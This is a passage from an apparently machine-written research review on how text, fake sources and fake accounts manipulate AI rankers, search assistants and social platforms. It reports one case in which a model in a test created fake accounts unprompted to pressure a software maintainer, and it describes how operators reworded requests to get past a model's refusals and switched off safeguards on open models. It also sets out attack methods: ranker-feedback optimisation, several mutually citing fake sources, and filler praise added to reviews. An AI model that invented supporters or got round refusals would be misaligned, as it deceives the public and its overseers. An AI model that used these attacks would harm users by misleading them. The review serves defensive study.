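| Method, with Llama as ranker | Gain | Places in a list of ten | Share of targets ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| Text optimised on the ranker's internal weights | 0.013 to 0.031 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 10% to 17% |
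| One attempt at persuasive text | 0.053 | 0.5 | 15% |
| General rewrite in several styles | 0.125 | 1.1 | 31% |
| Repeated attempts with feedback from the ranker | 0.179 | 1.6 | 32% |

Attackers who had the ranker's weights but not the platform's instructions did worst, because their text exploited quirks that disappeared when the instructions changed. Feedback from the ranker helped much more. A model gained about half a place when it wrote promotional text in a single attempt, and more than a place and a half when it could submit versions, see where they ranked and develop the best ones. This took an average of 74 runs of the ranker per item, which an agent can do easily and without the large audience that experiments on a social media feed require.

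However, the average gains are modest. GPT-4o mini's rankings were the hardest to change, and no method gained even one place out of ten with it. The rankers tested are also small or old by 2026 standards.

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Nimase and colleagues scored texts produced by one earlier method on two test programs. The texts gained 0.25 under that method's own program and 0.05 under the shared one. Much higher figures from other studies may therefore reflect the test as much as the method. In *SCI-Defense* (2026), for example, 1,152 optimised attacks put the item in the top three 57% of the time, compared with 17% without an attack.

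Filters caught some of the edits. Nimase and colleagues had another model judge whether each description was written to influence a ranking system, and set the threshold so that it flagged 6% of unedited descriptions. It flagged 74% of the rewrites that added statistics but only 31% of the general rewrites, and those it missed had most of the gain. A list of promotional words caught most of the general rewrites but few of those that added statistics. The two filters worked better together, but they flagged 10% of unedited descriptions.

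The benchmark did not test any live service. Nimase and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Samuel Pfrommer and colleagues, in which trial-and-error attacks that worked on test models also worked on commercial conversational search engines. This is evidence that the laboratory results can transfer, though those products have since changed.

### When every author does it

When one seller rises in a ranking, another falls and may respond. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds of this competition, using 120 queries on subjects from books to news, with five to ten documents per query. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents. After each round, a statistical model identified the five features that best distinguished the top tenth, such as length or the number of named sources. GPT-5.4 mini, instructed to keep the facts, then rewrote about 29% of the other documents to resemble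 the top tenth more closely on those features.

A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the documents' quality. At the start, documents that resembled the winners also tended to be better. Rewriting for rank weakened this correlation in all six subject areas, by 0.068 on average, though it stayed positive. When the rewriter targeted randomly chosen features instead, the correlation hardly changed in two of three areas and fell by 0.036 in the third, where rewriting for rank had lowered it by 0.104. So the decline seems to be due to rewriting for rank, and not just to repeated rewriting.

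In this simulation, the documents did not get worse overall and stayed about as varied as before, but the writers copied only features like length. In the contests between models, the writers could read and copy the winning texts, and variety fell. Real publishers can also read whatever ranks above them, so the contests are probably the better guide to variety.

### Several false sources are better than one

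Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested whether an assistant would recommend the attacker's product. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. A substitute search engine returned real Google results with one or three replaced by fabricated pages. The table gives the share of cases in which the model endorsed the product. Attacks that hid text from human readers or put the claim only in the search summary seldom worked, but the overall figure also includes them.

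| Model | All attacks | One fake institution | Three sources that agree | Three sources that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
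| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The choice of model mattered more than anything else. None of the 264 attacks on Claude Sonnet succeeded, so the true success rate of attacks on it in cases like these is probably below about 1.1%.

Manipulation succeeded more often when more distinct sources supported the claim, but repeating one source had no effect. In the social media simulation by Usman and Williamson, four hostile accounts persuaded other agents no better than one did, but those agents saw only one hostile post at a time. A search assistant receives the false sources together, and many models treat their agreement as confirmation. Inventing a clinic, a news report and a forum discussion that all recommend the same product used to take some work, but Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write their false sources, which people then reviewed.

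A fabricated page's position among the search results made little difference. People click mostly on the first few links, but a model can read all ten, so an attacker may only need to get a page into the top ten. Chen and colleagues assumed that the page was already there, so their percentages don't account for how hard it is to rank in a real search engine, where spam rules and link discounting still apply.

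A model that rejects whatever it doesn't recognise is hard to fool, but it also turns away honest newcomers. In a smaller test, where the models advised on add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the genuine OpenClaw assistant in 8 of 10 cases even when there was no attack. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. Defensive instructions that told models to check sources against each other reduced the attacks' success but didn't eliminate it.

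### Counting claims instead of reviews

If models mistake repetition for evidence, a platform could remove the repetition before the model sees it. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) tried this on product reviews in *ANTIDOTE*. They collected 131,459 reviews of 2,085 products from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. Only about 20% of the review text they sampled described anything specific about a product. Most of the rest was general praise or emotion, which makes fake praise easy to hide.

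Researchers took the product that a model ranked last and added to some of its reviews one sentence of praise that contained no information about the product. The more reviews they altered, the higher the model ranked it.

The defence has a language model break each review into claims. A claim has a feature, an observation about it and a positive or negative sign, such as "battery, lasts two days, positive". General praise contains no such claim, so it drops out. The model then groups claims that mean the same thing, and each group gets a value:

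x = 1 if at least one review makes the claim, and 0 if none does

Three hundred reviews that praise the battery in different words therefore count as one. This achieves the aim of a Sybil defence, which is to remove the advantage of using many identities, without the platform needing to identify which reviewers are real.

When Hou and colleagues added empty praise to every review of the lowest-ranked product, it rose 2 places with the full system. When the system extracted claims but did not merge them, the product rose 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 17 with Qwen3.5. Fabricated claims about specific features were harder to stop. The table shows how many places the product rose in lists of about 50 products.

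| Share of reviews with a fabricated claim | GPT-5.5, no defence | GPT-5.5, claims merged | Qwen3.5, no defence | Qwen3.5, claims merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| 60% | 28 | 13 | 33 | 14 |
| 100% | 40 | 14 | 44 | 16 |

Merging nearly stops the damage from growing with volume, but it does little about the first few lies. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the system checks whether a claim is true. An agent could also invent many different virtues instead of repeating one, and each would count separately.

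Merging also hides how common a fault is, which can be the most useful information in a set of honest reviews. If two hundred buyers say that a blender's lid cracks, the system records one negative claim, the same as for a single complaint that a competitor made up. The recommendations still improved slightly. On Taobao with GPT-5.5, the share of the top ten that suited the user rose from 56% to 57% with merging alone, and to 58% when the system also searched for a wider range of products. Another language model, rather than shoppers, judged whether the products suited the user.

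Merging raised the tokens (word fragments that models process and companies charge for) used per recommendation from about 87,000 to 150,000, and the waiting time from 20 to 23 seconds. The complete system used 197,000 tokens and took 34 seconds. A shop could lower the cost of each request by preparing the merged claims in advance and reusing them.

### Planted pages on live assistants

Merging repeated claims doesn't help when only one page discusses a subject. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on a personal website about the technology journalists who are best at eating hot dogs. It ranked Germain first and cited a championship that does not exist. According to an account quoted in Bruce Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews above Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating the page's claims within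 a day, but Anthropic's Claude was not. The OECD recorded the case in its AI incident monitor as *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026).

Despite Schneier's title, the speed suggests the assistants found the page by searching, since companies don't retrain their models overnight. The search consultant Lily Ray, who worked with Germain on the idea, ran a similar test in January. Ray published an AI-written article about a Google update that never happened, and was alarmed by the results. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray argues that AI search treats repetition as consensus, even when no human has checked any of the sources.

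These tests show that a planted page can reach the users of real products, which the laboratory studies mostly assume, but they don't show how often this works. The journalist chose a question that hardly anyone would ask and nobody else had answered, so the page had no competition. Getting an assistant to recommend a particular bank would require outranking many established pages.

### The Pravda network

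A dispute about Russian propaganda centres on the same question of competition. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and Kremlin supporters. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites seem to have few readers. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them.

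The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots because it published so many articles for so few readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group called this "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with text in the hope that models will learn it in training or find it in a search. A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated these stories in 33% of answers.

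*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, disputes this. Working from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025, its researchers repeatedly put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, collecting 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the site to support the falsehood.

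The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered. Almost all 34 came in answers to very specific questions that matched stories on Pravda sites. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false.

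The gap between 33% and 5% does little to show which explanation is right, because the two groups asked different questions and counted answers differently. The 416 answers also come from only 13 questions, asked 32 times each, and three of the questions were about claims that major news outlets had already debunked. A few more obscure questions could have changed the percentage substantially.

Citations of Pravda sites that cluster on obscure questions could result from a deliberate campaign as well as from an accidental gap. Someone who wanted chatbots to cite a little-known website would do best to write about subjects with no competition, as Germain did. This weakens the main argument against the grooming explanation, which is that successful grooming would make Pravda sites appear in answers to all kinds of questions. Maristany de las Casas (2025) writes in *Talking points* that hostile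 states may be targeting data voids, and Lawfare attributes some failures to the unintended effects of widely copied stories and others to deliberate attempts.

The data-void researchers are more convincing about how much this affects ordinary users, who seldom ask such narrow questions. The other side's argument about intent is reasonable, but it rests mainly on the network's odd ratio of articles to readers. Neither study shows that the articles changed what a model learned in training. When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, it has usually found the page in a search. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would be a better test of whether the articles affected training.

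Later results suggest that chatbots handle false stories fairly well. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in July 2026 about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left a falsehood entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the story most of the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures still gave useful context.

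NPR also reports on a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Publishing reliable articles on neglected subjects should therefore help, whether or not anyone set out to exploit the shortage of reliable sources.

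## Reports of AI agents manipulating real platforms

Thomas Germain's page about hot dogs was a demonstration, but other people use AI on real platforms for money or political influence. Since 2025, platforms, AI companies and journalists have described some of this activity. Each sees a different part of an operation. A platform can see how accounts log in and behave, but it often has to guess what software writes their posts. A company that hosts a model can read an operator's instructions, but it learns little about how many people saw the result. If an operator runs an open model on private computers, no AI company sees the instructions. Descriptions of the same campaign can therefore differ over how much the agents did.

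### Comments that lift a main account

The most specific report of AI aimed at a ranking signal concerns a network in Israel that Meta believes sold influence to several clients. In an August 2026 report, Meta said it had removed 1,044 Instagram accounts, 215 Facebook accounts and four Pages. The main accounts posed as news outlets, religious organisations and political activists, and targeted countries including France, Togo and Australia. Clusters of cruder accounts commented on their posts to raise engagement, a tactic the operators called "Mother-Child".

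The operators' software sent requests to an AI company's model, which wrote comments that fitted the posts. Such comments are harder to filter than the repeated phrases a script posts, and they may draw replies from real users.

About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Israeli network's Instagram accounts, and 32,500 followed at least one of its Pages. The operators spent about $100 on advertising, so they can't have bought much of this audience from Meta. By comparison, operators in France and Spain who worked for Russian interests spent about $21,400 on advertising, and their Pages had 184,200 followers. At most 1,044 of the Israeli network's Instagram followers could have been its own accounts, although the operators could have bought other followers elsewhere.

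These figures still don't show that the comments worked. People may have followed the main accounts because they liked the posts, which attacked politicians and immigrants in language that often spreads well without help. A good test would compare the reach of similar posts with and without the automated comments. Meta has the data to do this but did not publish such a comparison.

It is also doubtful whether the commenting accounts count as AI agents. Meta calls them automated and fairly unsophisticated, and doesn't describe a model that chose targets or changed tactics. They seem closer to scripted bots that used a language model to write their comments. An Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan similarly used clusters of fake accounts to boost its own pages, but Meta mentions no AI-written comments in that case. The network's Instagram accounts had about 77,200 followers.

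Every influence network in the report used generative AI in some form, so AI use cannot explain why only some found an audience. One Russian network invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, and gave its fictitious analysts AI-made portraits, matching videos, biographies and research papers. The network spent about $6,400 on advertisements. About 200 accounts followed its Pages, and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts.

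### IntelEye's ten thousand accounts

In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, which appeared on 18 September 2026 in The New York Times, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents from Chinese open models to run influence campaigns. Hundreds of these agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political posts and coordinated the messages. American officials said this was among the first uses of such agents for every stage of a campaign.

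The evidence for this comes mainly from unnamed officials and security researchers. They called the campaigns crude, according to ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), which carries a longer version of the article. The officials said that in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and the developer cannot shut the system down.

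IntelEye is a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its case is the best documented of these because one of the founders, Maor Sellek, answered questions. He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 social media accounts and given them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese open model, according to The Jerusalem Post. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents used them to comment on posts and raise engagement, but Sellek said they were not very successful.

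An American official said instead that the agents had created thousands of the accounts. If Sellek is right, IntelEye bought the accounts, so the agents never had to pass the phone checks at registration. Nine in ten of the purchased accounts did not work, so each usable one cost ten times the purchase price. Both descriptions could be partly true if IntelEye bought some accounts and the agents created others.

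Sellek denied that the company runs influence campaigns. He said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, meant to improve detection. He also conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026). Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts, and described the operation as a coordinated effort to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms.

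The accounts discussed Israel's coming national election and posted both for and against the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. That fits Sellek's explanation, because someone testing software has no reason to prefer a side. It would also fit a company building a product to sell to either side. In both cases, people who read the comments would have taken them for the views of voters. Morosini and colleagues avoided this problem in their audit of X by having their agents publish nothing, but that method can't measure whether comments gain reach. IntelEye could have asked a platform to cooperate, or used its own posts and shown them only to informed volunteers.

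The claim of little success is hard to assess because neither IntelEye nor Meta has published engagement figures. A founder who denies running an influence campaign also has a reason to play down its effect. The low survival rate of the accounts is more believable because it makes the company look less competent and is consistent with Meta's statement that it removed most of them.

No source connects IntelEye with the "Mother-Child" network. The Times traced two Israeli campaigns to private companies, and these may be the two. But Meta does not list Israel among the countries "Mother-Child" targeted, and Meta's report mainly covers the first half of 2026, whereas IntelEye's campaign took place over the summer.

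### Two descriptions of an Iranian network

The Iranian campaign in the Times article is very probably the same network as one in Meta's report, because the descriptions match closely, even in the number of followers. However, they differ on what the AI did. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* adds some details from a company spokesperson.

| | The New York Times | Meta |
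|---|---|---|
| Who ran the accounts | AI agents created them | Human operators in Iran |
| Use of AI | Every stage of the campaign | Some of the content, including memes |
| Size | Not given separately | 31 Instagram and 4 Facebook accounts |
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 on Instagram |
| Disguise | Ordinary Americans in major cities | Activists, students and graphic designers in American cities |
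| Tactics | Political memes, and comments that tagged journalists and politicians | The same, plus private requests to collaborate |
| Effect | Not given | "Moderate" reach, "meaningful but limited" engagement |

Both could be right, because American officials may have intelligence about the operators' computers that Meta lacks, and an agent that controls an account through a browser can look like a human user to the platform. Meta also says it disrupted several networks that were experimenting with automated production and distribution. It gives only the Israeli one as an example, so the Iranian network may have been another.

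On the published evidence, though, Meta's version needs fewer assumptions. One or two people could easily run 35 accounts, especially with a model to help make memes. The newspaper's unnamed officials offer no logs or instructions that outsiders could check. Coverage of the article also overstates Meta's support for its claims. Both ChinaTechNews and The Jerusalem Post quote Meta as saying that AI now works inside systems that distribute content with "minimal human intervention". In Meta's report, the phrase continues "per unit of output", and the company says only that its findings suggest this change. A person who sets up a thousand automated comments does little work per comment but may still make all the important decisions.

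The network seems to have gained its reach mostly through ordinary means. The Instagram accounts averaged at least 2,560 followers each, and meme pages can attract that many when people find them funny or agree with them. Meta doesn't say how many of the followers were real. The operators tagged well-known people, apparently hoping that a reply or share from a politician would show their posts to far more people. They also wrote privately to politicians and news outlets to propose joint posts, but a Meta spokesperson told Axios that nobody accepted.

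Much less is publicly known about the Chinese campaign. According to ChinaTechNews, officials said only that its operators experimented with the same combination of open models and agents.

### What an AI company can see

A developer that hosts its own model can answer some remaining questions about the Iranian network, because it can read an operator's requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that used its model Claude and that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Two of them targeted rankings or the numbers that make accounts look popular.

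The first was a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, which Anthropic linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build control panels for about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The software made each account look ordinary for a while before using it in a campaign. One setting controlled the number of artificial views for each client or target, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister.

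Software can easily generate a million views from 1,000 accounts, at 1,000 views each, but this may not do much for a post's rank. On X, views without other engagement help only if they raise the feed's predictions of how viewers will react. They could even lower those predictions, because a post with a million views and few likes looks like one that people ignore. A high view count may still impress human visitors or satisfy whoever is paying.

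The control panels recorded millions of views and likes for one senior Malaysian official. Anthropic could not verify these figures, which come from the operators' own software, and a vendor has a reason to show clients large numbers. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign spread into real communities.

Claude did most of its work in this operation before any post appeared. It wrote the account-management software and the methods for avoiding detection, rewrote articles for a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, and helped target voters in all 222 constituencies. Anthropic says the operators also used Claude to run the accounts, but doesn't describe a model deciding when each account should act. An ordinary program written by Claude may have done that. Such a system would look like scripted bots to the platform, although a few years earlier it would have taken a team of programmers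 to build.

Claude refused some requests, for example after it identified a dossier as political defamation. The operators then reworded their requests and continued. The refusals only delayed them, and Anthropic had to ban the account.

The second operation targeted search engines. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Claude rewrote real news stories with different political slants and wrote new ones. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts commented on and spread the material.

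The operators designed the articles to raise the sites' authority in search results, and told Claude to include in each one three or four links to other pages on the same site. Such links can help a search engine find pages, but, like those in a link farm, they only redistribute the score the site already has. Google's rule against mass-produced pages would also apply to such a network if its main purpose was to manipulate rankings.

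Anthropic found that most of the articles it identified drew little visible engagement. It says it stopped the operation before the network could build a real audience, but timing probably explains less of the poor result than this suggests. The sites were already publishing coordinated articles on 11 September 2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the network had at least eleven weeks to find readers.

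The coordination was also easy to see. On that September day, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The model could have varied the articles far more, and the software could have spread them over a week, but the operators had set up a fixed process for writing and publishing them. They had also put all 70 sites on shared infrastructure, which let investigators trace them to one account.

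Anthropic found that the influence operations it studied had the widest real reach when state media distributed their material. In the Central African Republic, for instance, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts for a local FM station, which already had listeners. The company acknowledges that its view is incomplete because it often stops operations while the operators are still preparing them. Some of what it saw was closer to office work than to manipulation. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. According to that article's summary, it is still unclear whether such campaigns influence public opinion.

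### Videos by the thousand on TikTok

*Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group AI Forensics, followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI-made videos. Together, the accounts had uploaded more than 43,000 videos and collected over 4.5 billion views. This is the largest reach in any of these reports, though the accounts may not have faked any engagement.

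The accounts posted many videos to see which would spread. TikTok often recommends videos from accounts that a viewer doesn't follow, so each upload gives even an unknown account a new chance to reach a large audience. As an invented example, suppose each video independently has a one in a thousand chance of going viral. An account that posts once a day would have about a 3% chance of a viral video in a month, while one that posts 11 a day, as the busiest accounts did, would have about a 29% chance. Someone who films and edits each video could hardly keep up that pace, but with AI tools each extra video takes little work.

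The number of new videos an account posted was still only weakly related to its views. The correlation was 0.20, so differences in posting account for only about 4% of the variation in views. None of the ten most active accounts was among the ten most viewed. One account posted 167 videos in the month and averaged 915 views on each, while another posted 144 and averaged about 70,000. The most viewed account, which specialised in animals, sports and other AI-made entertainment, received 98 million views. Frequent posting was more closely related to gaining followers, with a correlation of 0.57.

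Stanusch and colleagues call these accounts "agentic", but they inferred the automation from signs such as constant posting and near-identical videos, without seeing the instructions or the software. A person may have chosen the prompts and uploaded the videos, in which case the AI was a video tool rather than an agent. They also examine services that promise to automate much of this work, so fuller automation is plausible for some accounts.

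The sample probably makes the strategy look more successful than it is. To find accounts, the researchers set up a TikTok profile, watched AI-made videos to the end and skipped the others, and then collected whatever the feed recommended. This method could not find accounts whose videos TikTok never recommended. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is not representative. It can't show how many people post AI videos for months without attracting an audience.

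Real people apparently watched the videos, so most of this activity is also not manipulation in the sense of faking interest, but some of it deceived viewers in other ways. About 55% of the AI-made posts had no label saying they were AI-made, and one account that presented invented events as real footage got more than 85 million views before it disappeared, presumably because TikTok removed it. Some accounts may also have bought followers. Nineteen lost more than 100 followers each during the month, which the researchers suggest could be because TikTok removed fake ones.

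Accounts with high reach did not reliably earn money from TikTok. Of the 354 accounts, 129 had enough followers for its payment programme, but only 13% of their posts met the other requirements. Other accounts promoted health supplements, AI tools or courses on how to make such videos.

Doublespeed, an American startup backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, turned a similar idea into a service for advertisers. It used a phone farm, a large collection of real smartphones controlled by software, to run at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts that promoted products. In *AI Advertising Company Hacked*, Schneier (2025) quotes a report that a hacker got into the company's systems and could control more than 1,000 of the phones. The hack revealed which products the accounts were promoting. The accounts often did not disclose that their posts were advertisements.

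Real phones cost more than software that imitates them, but they remove a clue that platforms rely on. In the prize scam, for example, Meta found that a few devices controlled a very large number of accounts, whereas a farm can give each account its own phone. The quoted report doesn't say how many people saw Doublespeed's posts. Using an invented customer to recommend a product also misrepresents where the recommendation comes from, even if every like on the post is real.

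### Sites that rank by votes

On a site that ranks posts by votes, an operator can promote a post with fake votes, without having to guess a complicated formula. Digg, a revived site of this kind, shut down in 2026, saying that because of bots it could no longer trust that votes and comments were real. A new site is especially exposed because it has few real voters. If the leading post normally gets 50 votes, 60 fake ones are enough for first place, while the same 60 would hardly matter on a busy Reddit forum. The group that used fake accounts on Reddit likewise succeeded easily in a small forum but had less success in a large one.

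Digg's explanation is believable, but the company was accounting for its own failure. A site with too few real users would have serious problems with both bots and its business, and outsiders can't easily tell which came first. The shutdown also doesn't show how many of the bots were AI agents. Scripts can cast votes, and a language model is useful mainly when the accounts also have to comment.

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. All its members are supposed to be software, so an account isn't fake just because a machine runs it, but one owner can still control many accounts. The security company Wiz reported in February that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. An owner who told all their agents to vote for the same post would be carrying out a Sybil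 attack, even though every account was openly a machine. The ratio shows how easily people could inflate membership and votes, but not how often they coordinated votes.

Far fewer agents took part in the forum than had registered. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) uses a public archive of the forum's first ten weeks, which contains about 2.4 million posts and 992,000 comments by 175,000 agents. Fewer than half of those agents posted or commented at least five times.

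Moltbook has thousands of forums on separate topics. Li and colleagues trained nine recommendation methods on nine weeks of activity there and tested which ones best predicted the new forums that agents joined in the tenth week. Simple methods did best, such as recommending the most popular forums to every agent or recommending forums that tended to share members with those an agent already used. Methods designed to learn each agent's tastes did worse, and using the agents' public descriptions of themselves did not improve the predictions.

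If agents mostly go where others have gone, fake popularity should be a powerful way to attract them. This would agree with Hitz and colleagues' finding that language models are easier to sway than people. But the Moltbook study is only indirect evidence that popularity attracts agents, because its archive records what they wrote and not what they saw. Popular forums may have gained members because Moltbook displayed them more prominently, in which case the agents were following the site's ranking rather than other agents.

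Personal tastes were also hard to find because the data were sparse. After the researchers removed agents with fewer than five posts or comments, the remaining ones had used an average of only 2.2 forums each, too few to reveal much about the tastes of a person or a machine. The data were about a thirteenth as dense as a standard set of human film ratings. Li and colleagues found other differences from human users. For example, their predictions did not get worse as the gap between training and testing grew, whereas people's interests usually drift. Still, the failure of the more personal methods doesn't prove that agents have no lasting preferences.

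### Fake accounts that nobody asked for

The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that an AI model in a cybersecurity test had made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The case shows that a model can invent supporters to pursue another goal, though no ranking was involved.

This case differs from the campaigns for hire and the state operations, in which people wanted fake accounts before any software ran them. It is also better documented, because the institute set the task and could examine what the model did. An operator who told an agent to gain followers and later found that it had created fake ones would have little reason to publish this, and a platform that caught the accounts could not tell whether the operator or the agent had decided to create them.

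Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often agents decide to falsify popularity. Even on Moltbook, where many agents compete for votes, such decisions would be hard to identify because the files that tell each agent how to behave stay on its owner's computer. If an agent asked others to vote for its posts, outsiders could see the request but wouldn't know whether the owner had ordered it.

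### How common agent-run manipulation is

In the same August report that described the Israeli network, Meta said it had not yet seen people misuse agents "extensively at scale". This is consistent with the Times, whose sources described a handful of campaigns as the first of their kind. Meta also says that detection based on behaviour still works against AI-enabled networks, although it expects its advantage to shrink.

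Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation that Meta tracks, shows why experienced propagandists may be slow to adopt AI agents. For most of the time since late 2024, it has relied on huge numbers of simple ads, which Meta says it usually blocks before anyone sees them. Its operators have since added smaller campaigns with fake news brands and opinion polls. They pay for much of their distribution, so agents that provide cheaper comments and more convincing accounts would solve only part of their problem.

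The strongest evidence that agents are still uncommon comes from Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, which compares inauthentic pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The company trained software to recognise accounts that promote Russia or China, hide their affiliation, and either post automatically or pretend to be someone else. The number of these accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the accounts cut their posting by half. If operators had begun using agents to mass-produce accounts, the number should have risen sharply.

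Two Six Technologies concludes that operators have not widely adopted agents to create accounts. They may lack the skill, or X's defences may stop them. Instead, they reuse old accounts for new campaigns. They seem to use AI mainly to improve their posts. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. The typical pro-Russian account now posts in six languages, up from two.

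The software's average precision was 86%, so 86 of every 100 accounts it flagged were correctly flagged. Its average recall was 83%, so it found 83 of every 100 accounts it should have. These errors largely cancel in the totals. If the software flags 1,000 accounts, 860 of them are correctly flagged, and if those are 83% of the real total, that total is about 1,036. The size estimates should therefore be fairly good for accounts like those in the company's test data, but they could be much too low for a new kind of account that the analysts had not learned to recognise.

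According to The Jerusalem Post, Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can blend in and look more like human users. The company found that the accounts had become less like bots. They posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. People could have programmed these habits into a script, but agents could also be running some of the old accounts. A stable number of accounts is good evidence that nobody is mass-producing new ones in this group, but weaker evidence about what controls the existing ones.

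Two Six Technologies also excluded many of the accounts most relevant to agents, including temporary accounts made for a single story and accounts that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. Its definition would also exclude accounts that sell products and most of the Iranian and Israeli accounts in the reports by Meta and the Times, whatever software ran them.

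Language models may already be common among commercial accounts. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to reply to people automatically, according to the marketing agency Relevant Audience. That is almost twice the highest total that Two Six Technologies found for Russia and China combined. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, objected specifically to AI that engages with users without human involvement. Replies are an obvious target because they put an unknown account in front of someone else's audience and X's formula rewards them. The 42,000 figure is not a count of agents, because a simple program can pass a post to a chatbot and publish the answer without any planning.

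Most known campaigns have had poor results, which gives operators little reason to hurry. On X, a typical inauthentic account in the Two Six study got one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, about 15 pro-Russian accounts did much better, with tens of thousands of followers and an average of 17 to 22 reactions per post, though some of those reactions came from other fake accounts. In 2026, 72% of their posts were original, compared with 10% across all the inauthentic accounts. Original posts may have helped them find an audience, or operators may have put their best work into accounts that already had one.

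Counts of this kind depend on people recognising the accounts and being able to monitor the models. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argued in the Times that open models give operators a new level of autonomy because no company can intervene, according to ChinaTechNews. With open models, no company has a record of the instructions either. Anthropic could read the request for a million views in Malaysia because the operators were using its service. If they had used the same software with a downloaded model, X would have had to work out what was controlling the 1,000 accounts from the accounts alone.

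## How platforms detect manipulation, and what audits show

A platform that cannot read an operator's instructions has to recognise fake accounts from the traces they leave, such as how an account signs up and logs in, its history, and whether its activity matches that of other accounts. AI agents make some of these traces much easier to fake but hardly affect others.

### Checks at sign-up and log-in

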